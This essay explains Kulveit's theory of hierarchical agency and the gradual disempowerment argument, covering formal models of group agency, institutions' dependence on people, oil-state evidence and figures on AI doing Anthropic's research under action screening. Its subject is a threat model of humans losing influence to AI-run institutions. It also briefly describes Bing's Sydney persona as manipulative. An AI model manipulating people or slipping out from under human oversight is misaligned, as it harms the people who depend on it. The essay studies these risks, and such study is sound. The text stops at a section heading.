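# Hierarchical agency and the gradual disempowerment argument

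## What hierarchical agency means

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need human labour and participation, and that AI could remove that need. Observers routinely say that companies and states, which consist of people, have goals that no single member holds. If they are right, the argument is about how a whole with goals relates to parts that have goals of their own. Kulveit had been looking for a theory of that relation since at least 2022.

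Kulveit, who founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague, uses the term hierarchical agency for situations in which it is useful to describe both a whole and its parts as agents. The whole is a superagent and the parts are its subagents. A corporation is a superagent to its departments, and each department is a superagent to its staff, so a department is both a subagent and a superagent. He finds the same pattern in states and citizens, social movements and followers, and bodies and cells.

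### When a group counts as an agent

The definition of "agent" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. One can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), consider what the system is for (the design stance), or attribute beliefs and goals to it and expect it to act sensibly on them (the intentional stance). In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit told Daniel Filan that he counts a system as an agent when its intentional description is "short and efficient". A listener who hears "the cat is chasing the mouse" can predict roughly where the cat will go next, while a physical description of the cat would be enormously long. Under this definition, a system can be an agent without being conscious or having a single brain.

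A company easily passes this test for agency. Someone who knows that a company wants a larger market share and expects a rival to cut prices can predict a good deal of its behaviour without having met any of its employees. An ant colony also passes, because the goals of surviving, growing and protecting the queen predict its behaviour better than an account of how individual ants interact. A crowd in a shopping mall fails, because the habits of individual shoppers and the physics of crowds already explain what it does. The AI model Claude proposed these three examples in Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), which is written as a dialogue between them, and Kulveit accepted them. In the discussion under the post, he added a university tea appreciation society, which has a little agency, enough to book a room and recruit members, but far less than any student in it. The "super" in "superagent"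 therefore means only that the whole contains the parts, and the whole may well be the weaker agent.

The test is permissive, and Kulveit concedes that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from "a bunch of agents hanging out together". *A Matter of Time* (2026), a general theory of agency that starts from living systems, sets a much stricter standard. It requires a collective to regenerate the constraints that hold it together, to have its own standard of what counts as staying viable, and to sense and control things in ways that its members' agency does not already account for. Cities, nations and institutions can have memory and make plans without meeting this standard. Someone who calls a state an agent in Kulveit's sense claims only that we can predict what it does by attributing goals to it.

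Kulveit also applies the frame to single minds, treating competing desires as subagents. He suggests that some people run an "internal dictatorship" in which one part suppresses the rest. One commenter replied that a human mind is poorly modelled as many agents, that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that it is not very useful. The objection is relevant because usefulness is Kulveit's own criterion. But it does not apply to companies and states, which are the superagents that matter for gradual disempowerment.

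### The missing vertical theory

Game theory already describes very well, in mathematical terms, how agents on the same level interact, such as competing firms or states threatening other states. In its 2022 founding announcement, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group called this tradition "horizontal game theory". The group wanted a vertical counterpart for relations between a composite agent and its parts.

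Several existing theories describe some aspects of hierarchical agency. Social choice theory describes the upward direction, how individuals combine their preferences into a collective decision by voting or other means, but it offers no easy way to express what it means for a corporation to want more loyal employees. In models of markets, traders and prices influence each other, but Kulveit objects that traders can do nearly nothing except buy and sell. Letting them make even a few deals outside the market changes the dynamics, and, as Filan pointed out, people inside a company also talk to and advise one another. Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, can divide an agent from its environment in many ways, but the objects in it have no goals.

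Kulveit derives three requirements from these shortcomings. The theory must use the same type of object at every level, so that it is "scale-free" and doesn't assume in advance which level contains the real agents. A model in which agents vote to produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. The theory must also be expressive enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels, different beliefs at different levels, and goals that one level has about another. Finally, its objects must represent intentionality, meaning something like beliefs and goals.

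The cult is the most difficult case. As Kulveit describes it, members lose some of their agency to the cult, until they behave like slightly robotic executors of a strategy that benefits the group. Yet they approve of what they are doing. Their current preferences match the cult's almost perfectly, so an analyst who compares utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) will find almost no conflict. To register the harm, a theory has to represent the cult's influence on what its members want. A well-functioning family also has some agency as a unit, but its members can do more because they belong to it. Kulveit would like to define the difference precisely enough to say when a superagent is being kind to its subagents, but he leaves open how to measure the empowerment involved. Too much agency can also move from the superagent to its subagents, in which case the superagent weakens or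 falls apart.

Kulveit compares the missing theory to game theory before von Neumann, when people discussed conflict and cooperation in war, gambling and ethics without a common mathematics. The commenter who doubted the many-agent mind also worried that AI alignment relies too heavily on formal methods, whereas economists, political scientists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of their subjects and combine many tools to understand the whole. Kulveit answered that his problem is unusual because he wants to specify how an AI system's values should be allowed to change. An instruction in ordinary words, such as "make what you read less surprising", depends on how the system interprets "surprising", and heavy training may distort that interpretation. A mathematical objective should hold up better. This is a stronger reason to want formalism for training AI systems than for institutions,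 where a rough account of who depends on whom may be good enough.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works independently, shares the ambition but dislikes the name "hierarchical agency". He writes in the mentor profile *Richard Ngo* that existing frameworks do poorly at describing agents that merge with, threaten or recursively model one another. A theory can be hierarchical without being scale-free, for example if its three layers do three different things. Ngo prefers "coalitional" agency because coalitions divide into smaller coalitions at every level.

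The standard way to merge several utility maximisers into one is to have the new agent maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to the amount they get. The merged agent then gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, it does not care who gets what. Ngo concludes that coalitions would do better to agree on a procedure that each member does best by following honestly, such as "I cut, you choose". One commenter objected that a merger already amounts to maximising such a sum if no alternative would make one party better off without hurting the other. Another argued that Alice and Bob would both accept a deal that gives all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, provided they agreed before knowing who that would be. Ngo replied that such a deal rewards lying about costs, and that whoever stood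 to get no more cake would abandon it. He acknowledges that a procedure for combining members need not have beliefs or goals of its own, but conjectures that a suitable mixture of prediction markets, auctions and votes would have them. Without its own beliefs and goals, a coalition fails Kulveit's requirement that the whole be an agent too.

### Two coins and a joint intention

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, answered Kulveit with a toy model of when a group has an intention. In the single-agent case, the agent's decision and the state of the world together fix the probabilities of various outcomes. An observer may attribute intent to the decision if some belief and utility function give it strictly higher expected utility than every alternative. The belief may depend on the decision, so the agent can expect the world to respond to what it does. For a group,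 the model treats the members' choices as a single joint decision and everyone else's choices as part of the world.

Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a fair coin, and both flip. Each flip makes sense individually. If the first player wants the results to match and believes the second will counter any definite choice with its opposite, then choosing heads or tails would certainly lose, while flipping would win half the time. The second player's flip makes sense in the same way if that player wants a mismatch and expects the first to copy any definite choice.

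For the pair taken as one agent, this explanation is no longer available. There is no opponent left outside to hold beliefs about. Two flips produce each of the four outcomes with probability ¼, so for any joint utility function *u* the expected utility is

¼ [*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)].

When both players flip, the pair's expected value is an average over the four outcomes, so it cannot exceed the value of the best one. The players could have secured that outcome by choosing the corresponding sides, so flipping is never the unique best choice. It ties for best only when all four outcomes are worth the same, in which case every joint decision ties. If both players had chosen heads, setting *u*(HH) to 1 and the rest to 0 would give a joint intention.

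The best choice must be *unique* because, if ties were enough, an observer could attribute intent to any behaviour by supposing that the agent is indifferent to everything. Under this requirement, two agents can each act intentionally without together forming a third agent. Kosoy called the model extremely simplistic and was not fully convinced by the hierarchical frame, but agreed that someone should answer the question of when many agents count as one. The model addresses only that question. It gives the pair no way to change what either player wants, so it cannot represent a cult.

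### Formal theories from 2025 and 2026

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, meet the same-type requirement directly. In their theory an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the outcomes it makes likely are the ones it favours. A composite agent is a distribution as well. To form it, one multiplies the members' probabilities together, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the result to sum to one:

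*P*(*o*) ∝ *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ.

A member's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the member assigned to that outcome. A member gains from joining the group if its expected welfare is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

With only two possible outcomes, two members who differ can never both gain, because the group's distribution lies between theirs and so gives at least one of them a lower chance of the outcome it prefers. Both can gain when there are three outcomes. Suppose two members each give 70 per cent to a shared favourite, 29.9 per cent to a private second choice, and 0.1 per cent to the other's second choice. With equal weights, the group puts about 95 per cent on the shared favourite, because each member all but rules out the other's second choice. Each member's expected welfare rises from −0.62 to −0.53, since the higher chance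 of the favourite outweighs the lower chance of the second choice.

One of their theorems comes close to Kulveit's concerns. It shows that a member can gain from joining a group while a part of that member loses. For example, a merger can benefit a department and harm someone in it. However, the measure still doesn't detect the loss in the cult case. If a group remakes a member until the member's distribution equals the group's, the gap between the two welfare figures is exactly zero.

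*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) instead defines a group as an agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts what it does. This is close to a mathematical version of the intentional stance. The paper uses one causal model of the members and a coarser one of the group, and requires their predictions about the effects of interventions to be consistent. Like Kosoy, it has to rule out trivial agents, since anything counts as an agent with a constant utility function. It therefore requires a non-trivial agent to change its behaviour when circumstances change.

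The researchers tested this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and checked whether a model that treated each country as a single agent could predict the new pollution levels better than a baseline that always predicted the old ones. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others, the single-agent model's error was 95 per cent lower than the baseline's. Under median voting it was 89 per cent lower, and when a randomly chosen citizen decided, it was 9 per cent higher. That failure may be partly due to the difficulty of fitting the model to a random rule. The simulation is a deliberately simple proof of concept, but it suggests that whether a country behaves like an agent depends on its institutions as well as its people.

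Countries and citizens both make decisions and have utility functions in this framework, so it does well on sameness of type and on goals. It is weaker on expressiveness, because the country-level model is a coarser description of the same events, and the changes in citizens' preferences come from outside, as they might through a tax or an advocacy campaign. In the voting example, no country acts on its own citizens to change what they want. Jørgensen and colleagues also say that a theory of when collective agency will emerge still has to be developed. Neither framework yet meets all three of Kulveit's requirements, and both fall short on the downward influence that the cult example was meant to illustrate.

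## From superagents to the gradual disempowerment argument

The worry behind *Gradual Disempowerment* is older than these formal theories. It appears in a footnote to the 2022 announcement of Kulveit's Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, in support of the claim that the lack of a vertical game theory is a critical bottleneck for AI alignment. The group wrote that various superagents hold a great deal of power, often more than individual humans do. It argued that if AI improves continuously, without one system suddenly leaping ahead, superagents will probably keep that power even if their substrate, meaning whatever does their thinking, "gradually changes from humans to machines". The group did not explain in the footnote why this change would be bad for people, and it offered the argument only as a rough intuition.

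In the announcement, the group also objected to studying one relationship at a time. Researchers typically try to align the first powerful AI with its creators and assume that the AI will then solve other problems, such as politics. The group thought it quite likely that these problems are entangled. For example, an AI system that is good at modelling and persuading people would affect politics and geopolitics even if its developers had aligned it. One commenter replied that the problem between developers and a single AI is far more difficult and more lethal than any other, which would make institutions a secondary concern. Part of this disagreement is about forecasts. Kulveit told Filan in 2024 that he does not expect the first really powerful AI to overwhelm everyone else and settle the remaining questions. If he is wrong, institutions will not have time to change their substrate gradually,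 as the rest of the argument requires.

### The argument in May 2024

The interview with Filan took place in May 2024, eight months before the paper, and it supplies the mechanism that the footnote lacks. Kulveit's reasoning has four steps:

1. Companies and states do most of their thinking with human brains, although they also use spreadsheets and other machinery.
2. They therefore have instrumental reasons to be nice to people. They need those brains, and people have some bargaining power.
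3. A company or state can gradually move its thinking to AI and go on being an agent.
4. Human brains then become less useful to it, people lose bargaining power, and "we will lose this niceness by default".

Kulveit's definition almost directly implies that an institution could remain an agent after software replaces its human staff, because whether goals predict a system's behaviour does not depend on what the system consists of. Kulveit himself was more cautious, saying that the corporation would continue to be an agent, "kind of". The definition also does not guarantee that the institution's goals stay the same. A bank might hand its lending, hiring and planning to AI systems and still behave predictably, but in pursuit of goals that no human manager gave it.

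Kulveit said that people get "lots of niceness" for instrumental reasons. As evidence, he pointed to states whose income comes from diamonds or oil, which he expects to be less democratic on average. His claim leaves room for other sources of niceness, such as laws, habits and officials who care about the people they serve, and some of these could outlast the need for human brains. To avoid the risk, he said, one would probably have to specify how a composite system can be nice to individuals who are no longer useful to it. This is the same difference as between the cult and the well-functioning family, with a state or a company as the whole.

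Filan remarked that an institution still consists of people, and that people deal with it through other people. Kulveit answered that an institution could consist of a mixture of humans and AIs. A superagent will always depend on its parts, which until now has always meant depending on humans. But if many of the parts are AIs, it can look after what it depends on and still neglect the humans.

In November 2024, two months before the paper came out, Kulveit called a theory of hierarchical agency the most ambitious direction he had worked on in the past few years. He still held this frame when he and his co-authors published the argument. The paper mainly added to the interview a discussion of culture, an account of how failures in one system spread to others, and the claim that the process could end in human extinction.

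### A company that is changing its substrate

The shift of thinking from people to AI is unusually well documented at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, which began publishing figures on it in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 per cent in March. AI collaborated with humans on more than 90 per cent of the research, and Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of it.

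Programming changed earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic remained the same company in the ordinary sense throughout, and an observer who assumed its goal was to build leading AI models would have predicted its behaviour about as well at the end as at the beginning. The substrate shift would look like this in its early stages.

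The 26 per cent is a weak measure of how much thinking has moved. It rests on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it covers research and development, which leaves out most of what a board or a finance department does. Outside evidence is limited too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic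 redacted it. An AI developer is also likely to adopt AI sooner than a bank or a ministry.

More importantly, these figures measure only the shift of work to AI. They do not show that Anthropic's employees have lost bargaining power or that the company treats anyone worse. People still supervise the work. *When AI builds itself* describes the most senior work at the company as deciding which problems are worth working on, and a firm could hand much of its research to AI before handing over those decisions.

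Soni also reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that the company screened every action before it went ahead. In a month, the screening made more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Such screening helps keep the agents obedient to the company, but it would not help with the problem Kulveit described, in which the agents do exactly what the company wants and the company no longer has much reason to want what is good for people.

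### The paper's vocabulary and its other roots

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument in different words. It refers to companies and states as "societal systems", a term that also covers the economy and culture. It describes the niceness that institutions show for instrumental reasons as implicit alignment, which it traces to their reliance on human labour and cognition. Kulveit had spoken of superagents that move their cognition to an AI substrate, while the paper describes systems that become less reliant on people. The paper does not cite the 2022 announcement, the interview, the November post or Dennett.

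The older frame is easiest to recognise in the paper's proposals for research. One of its suggestions for strengthening human influence is research into "the relationship between humans and larger multi-agent systems", which is close to a description of vertical game theory. *Gradual Disempowerment* also calls for work on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping human values and agency intact within complex systems of people and machines. The 2022 announcement had already proposed studying ecosystems of AI services in which no single agent is strong enough to take over. The paper also asks what it means for large, complex systems to serve the interests of individuals, which is close to Kulveit's question of when a superagent is being kind to its subagents. The shared mechanism is much better evidence of a link than the common metaphor of an "ecosystem", because Kulveit had described that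 mechanism step by step before the paper existed.

However, six people wrote the paper, and they may not all think in terms of superagents. Only Kulveit and Nora Ammann list Kulveit's research group as an affiliation. Raymond Douglas, who shares equal credit with Kulveit, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud do not. Krueger had his own related line of work. In 2020 he and Andrew Critch urged researchers to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting, and the 2022 announcement listed their programme among the most closely related.

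The paper acknowledges several other predecessors. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered an economy in which AI competes so successfully with workers that basic necessities become unaffordable. Paul Christiano predicted a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure, while "greedy" patterns expand their own influence. Critch and Stuart Russell described companies that automate under competitive pressure and increasingly trade with other automated companies, until none of them has a commercial reason to protect human well-being. Robin Hanson imagined an economy of uploaded human minds that runs too fast for ordinary people, and later warned that cultures drift in harmful directions when there is too little selection for beneficial ones.

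As *Gradual Disempowerment* presents them, none of these ideas needs a theory of how wholes relate to their parts, though Christiano's comes closest to needing one. The 2022 announcement compared his influence-seeking patterns to "molochs", its term for emergent patterns that acquire some agency and begin to pursue their own goals. The paper therefore draws on at least two lines of work, one on hierarchical agency and one on competition and automation, which were already connected before 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not explain why it leaves out the language of superagents. Kulveit returned to that language later in 2025, when he replied to critics.

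### Which societal systems are superagents?

Companies are the clearest case and easily pass Kulveit's test. They have plans, budgets and people with authority to act for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses a 2021 paper by Dominic Leggett, who calls corporations "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose" and argues that where regulation is weak, shareholders' interests can legally oblige them to do harm.

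The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit independently reached a similar view of organised groups in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as a system that has representations of its environment, has motivations, and acts on both. Their main argument is about groups that have to answer several connected questions by voting. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a factory if and only if demand will be strong and the city will grant a permit.

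| | Strong demand? | Permit? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects what follows from them. The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on demand and on the permit and letting those answers decide. It will then build the factory although two of its three directors think it should not. To be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject, so counting the members' opinions on a question does not always show what the group thinks. List and Pettit conclude that such groups are agents in their own right, although everything they think and do depends on their members.

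This supports Kulveit on two points. It gives a reason besides easier prediction to treat the whole as an agent. Also, the definition of an agent does not require the parts to be human, since it is about functions. List and Pettit's introductory example of an agent is a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright.

States fit nearly as well, at least when their institutions can reach a decision and carry it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to hierarchical agency in a passage about states whose goals differ from those of their citizens. According to the paper, states might in the worst case become "totalitarian, self-serving entities" that optimise for their own persistence and power and treat humans as threats or inconveniences. It adds that states have always had some incentive to preserve themselves, but their dependence on the population has held that incentive in check.

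The economy as a whole does not fit the description of a superagent well. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, logistics workers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, have built and maintained a long supply chain. What each of them gains explains the result, and saying that the economy wants people to have coffee adds nothing. In this respect the economy is more like the crowd in the shopping mall than the ant colony, though it can still harm people if the incentives change. Filan mentioned theoretical models in which a market does form a single reasoner, for example when many simple traders bet on the truth of mathematical statements. But those markets have a designer who uses the prices to produce one set of beliefs or one decision. Nobody does this for an ordinary economy, where the superagents are the firms.

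The paper describes culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas, practices and beliefs compete and spread according to how well they replicate and persist, much as organisms do. One of its examples is Sydney, an emotionally volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Copying and selection explain this spread without assuming that Sydney was trying to survive, though one could describe it that way.

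Some parts of a culture are more plausibly agents than others. Kulveit counts social movements and cults as superagents. A church or a political party can recruit members, make decisions and change its tactics when they fail, whereas a fashion or a rumour cannot, however many people it reaches.

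## How dependence on people keeps institutions aligned, and how AI weakens it

Kulveit and colleagues call a societal system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. This is a low bar. A fairly well aligned system can still produce wars and pollution, and it need not be just. Their argument consists of six claims, which amount to five premises and a conclusion:

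1. Economies, states and other societal systems are fairly well aligned today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human acts such as voting, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
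5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the others.
6. Therefore, if the systems become increasingly misaligned, especially all together, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case they could not even keep themselves alive.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours supports the first premise by pointing out that the human population has so far grown greatly, and that people have become richer and live longer.

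The acts in the second premise, which include voting, striking, boycotting a company and refusing to work in an industry, produce explicit alignment. Implicit alignment arises because institutions need people, and it requires no such acts. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment contributes more to keeping institutions aligned, at least in states, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. The two are also closely connected. A strike, for example, succeeds only if the employer needs the strikers.

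The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is conditional and leaves open whether reliance on people will fall. To argue that it will, the paper points to competition. Firms that insist on strict human oversight may lose to firms that give it up. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers pay social contributions and obey safety rules for people but have few such obligations for software. Once a skill looks likely to be automated, people have less reason to learn it, which makes automation even more attractive.

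Even if institutions do come to rely less on people, losing that reason to serve them wouldn't by itself give institutions a reason to harm them. The fourth premise describes part of such a reason, since it concerns existing rewards for harmful outcomes.

### The economy: workers and consumers

People matter to the economy as workers and as consumers, and they can consume mainly because they are paid for work. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70 per cent of GDP, close to the figure of about 68 per cent in official accounts for 2024. They also say that labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, but recent figures fit that claim less well.

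According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.8 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The newsletter Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* gives 63.9 per cent for the same series in early 2000. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. That share is on course to be below half in 2026, which would be the only such year since 1929. Neither measure is directly comparable with the paper's 60 per cent, because nonfarm businesses produce only about 76 per cent of GDP, and pay and benefits leave out what self-employed people earn.

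AI is unlikely to explain most of this decline. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, shows that the business series fell by 1.8 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. That puts it near 53.8 per cent in mid-2025, so about ten of the eleven points lost since 2000 had been lost by then. Employers still need workers, although workers are receiving a smaller share of what they produce. Over the same year, hours worked rose by 0.2 per cent and output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent, while real hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent.

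Rising wages would not refute the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations, in which wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do them all.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, living on investments or a basic income, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. Most economic activity might eventually go to building computing infrastructure for purposes no human cares about. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, where food could be expensive even if entertainment is still cheap. AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things only humans want.

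Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this does not follow from the end of wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn something, competition among easily copied AI workers may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax the rest. Davidson expects extreme inequality among humans, with some of them still firmly in charge.

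Kulveit replied that it is hard to hold a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it. The paper gives the example of English landowners, who began the industrial revolution rich and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning capital may not protect today's owners, but it doesn't settle whether humans as a group would lose out, because the landowners lost power to other people. Davidson and Kulveit largely agree that people who own little would lose most of their economic influence if wages ended.

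### Culture: human hosts

Ideas and practices have always needed people to remember them and pass them on. Some, such as recipes, crafts and methods of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who use them. Others exploit human weaknesses, but the damage they can do has been limited, because a community ruined by a belief tends to lose out to its neighbours, and the belief declines with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have a handful.

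AI could take over each of the roles that people play in this process. It can write the songs and arguments, choose which ones to circulate, and increasingly be the audience too. A creed that forbade its followers to have children could then keep spreading without human followers. While humans are still the audience, AI could also make harmful culture more effective by testing huge numbers of variations to find what holds people's attention. This is an example of the fourth premise, since media companies already profit from attention whether or not it benefits the viewer.

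Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the states where they live. Human culture might likewise flourish but have little influence on how most of the world runs. Absolute disempowerment would mean a culture that people could no longer understand, or one in which people served as a resource in ideological battles between AI systems.

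Davidson accepts that the old limit on harmful ideas would disappear, and calls this one of the paper's best points. But he expects another limit to remain. If humans still have most of the money, they will decide what sells, and people visibly harmed by AI content will lose status while others copy those who are thriving. Kulveit answers that this treats preferences as fixed, although culture largely forms them. He points to anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no economic power but, he says, influence American political discussion, even among the very rich. If he is right, cultural influence does not simply follow wealth. Davidson replies that humans would also own the AI systems that produce the culture. That helps only if the owners want something better than engagement.

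### States: taxpayers, officials and soldiers

States need people to pay taxes, administer the law and fight. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security forces, and it can't treat the people it recruits from too badly without risking a coup or a mutiny. Individual officers can refuse an order to fire. Officials and judges use discretion in applying rules, and most tax collection relies on people paying without being forced.

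AI could replace all three groups. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, software could process claims and draft laws, and automated surveillance and weapons could do much of what police and soldiers do now. A government would become more efficient and might reduce crime, but protest and refusal to cooperate would threaten it less.

Some invented numbers illustrate how this could change a government's behaviour. Suppose that a state has revenue of 100, of which 80 depends on its citizens, and that they would withhold half of that 80 if they had no political rights. Granting rights costs the state 25, in programmes it would rather not fund and decisions it would rather make alone. If it refused, it would lose 40 in revenue, so it grants them.

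Now suppose that AI companies supply most of the revenue and only 10 depends on citizens, while everyone's values stay the same. Refusing rights would lose the state 5 in withheld contributions, so a state deciding afresh would not grant rights that cost 25. A state in which people already have rights would save 25 and lose 5 by removing them, but it would also bear the costs of removal, such as those of defying courts or putting down protests. It removes the rights only if those costs are less than 20.

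In general, if an amount *D* of revenue depends on citizens, who can withhold a fraction *w* of it, and rights cost the state *R*, the state grants them when *wD* > *R*. With *w* at a half and *R* at 25, this holds only while *D* is above 50. As *D* falls from 80 towards 50, citizens lose bargaining power, but the government behaves exactly as before. The state could also stop granting rights without any change in revenue. If better surveillance reduced the fraction that citizens can withhold from a half to a quarter, they could withhold only 20 even with *D* at 80, which is less than the 25 that rights cost.

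In the relative version of disempowerment, citizens of such a state still vote, but politicians depend on AI systems to determine what to enact and even what the law is. In the absolute version, the state works against its citizens, and they cannot follow its rules without AI to interpret them.

### Evidence from oil states

Rentier states come closest to a test of the third premise. They get most of their income from external sources such as oil revenue, so they depend less on taxing their citizens. If dependence on citizens keeps states responsive, rentier states should be less democratic than others.

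Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, after allowing for income, religion and their earlier level of democracy. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil states can tax little and spend freely, they can afford larger security forces, and their economies may grow without the education and specialised work that elsewhere lead people to demand a say in government. The low-tax explanation most directly matches the gradual disempowerment argument.

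Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil countries differ from others in many ways that a comparison may miss, and a badly governed country may rely on oil because little else in its economy works. Haber and Menaldo therefore assembled much longer historical series to test whether each country became more authoritarian as it came to rely more on resources. Countries generally did not, and many of the tests pointed to a slight benefit for democracy.

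Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross reanalysed these data in 2014 and argued that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments nationalised oil industries that foreign companies had controlled. That timing fits the dependence argument, because oil can make a government less dependent on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. If the same holds for AI, its effect would depend on whether states manage to tax or own the AI industry. Anar Ahmadov's meta-analysis, also from 2014, found a negative association between oil and democracy overall, with large differences between regions. Ross's 2015 review of the field concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This finding is narrower than the paper's argument requires, because a resource can keep dictators in power without turning democracies into dictatorships.

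When Kulveit raised resource-rich states in their 2024 interview, Filan objected that Norway has plenty of oil and Australia has enormous mines, yet both are democratic. Kulveit answered that such countries typically had decent institutions before they had the resources, and that individual countries do little to refute a claim about averages. Norway fits his explanation, since it already had a long and stable democratic tradition when it became oil-rich, according to a Gulf Research Blog post. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, describes a similar pattern in economic growth: resource-rich countries have grown more slowly on average, but some, such as Norway and Botswana, have done well while others, such as Nigeria and Venezuela, have not.

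In the illustration above, Norway is a state where removing rights would cost more than 20. Kulveit's reply also gives people in established democracies a reason for optimism, because their institutions will have come before AI, as Norway's came before oil. Whether that protects them depends on what makes rights hard to remove. Norway's oil pays for a great deal, but people still staff its courts, ministries and army and do most of the work in the rest of its economy. AI could replace those people too, which would make rights easier to remove as well as easier to refuse. No oil state has gone through that change, so the evidence from oil states tests only part of what the paper predicts.

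Schooling supports this argument less clearly. Kulveit and colleagues write that states invested in public education because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and that universal schooling can be understood as a response to this dependence on citizens. But one of their sources, Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), gives a different explanation. Using data from Europe and Latin America, and a closer study of Chile after its 1859 civil war, Paglayan found that governments expanded primary schooling after internal conflict had frightened them, hoping to teach the masses to obey.

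This still shows a state responding to people whose cooperation it needed, but it responded by trying to change what they wanted, much as a cult does with its members. A state that depends on its citizens has a reason to care how they behave, and it can sometimes get the behavior it needs more easily by indoctrinating them than by serving them. The paper's example is therefore better evidence that dependence leads states to invest in people than that it aligns states with them.

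### Why the systems may not correct one another

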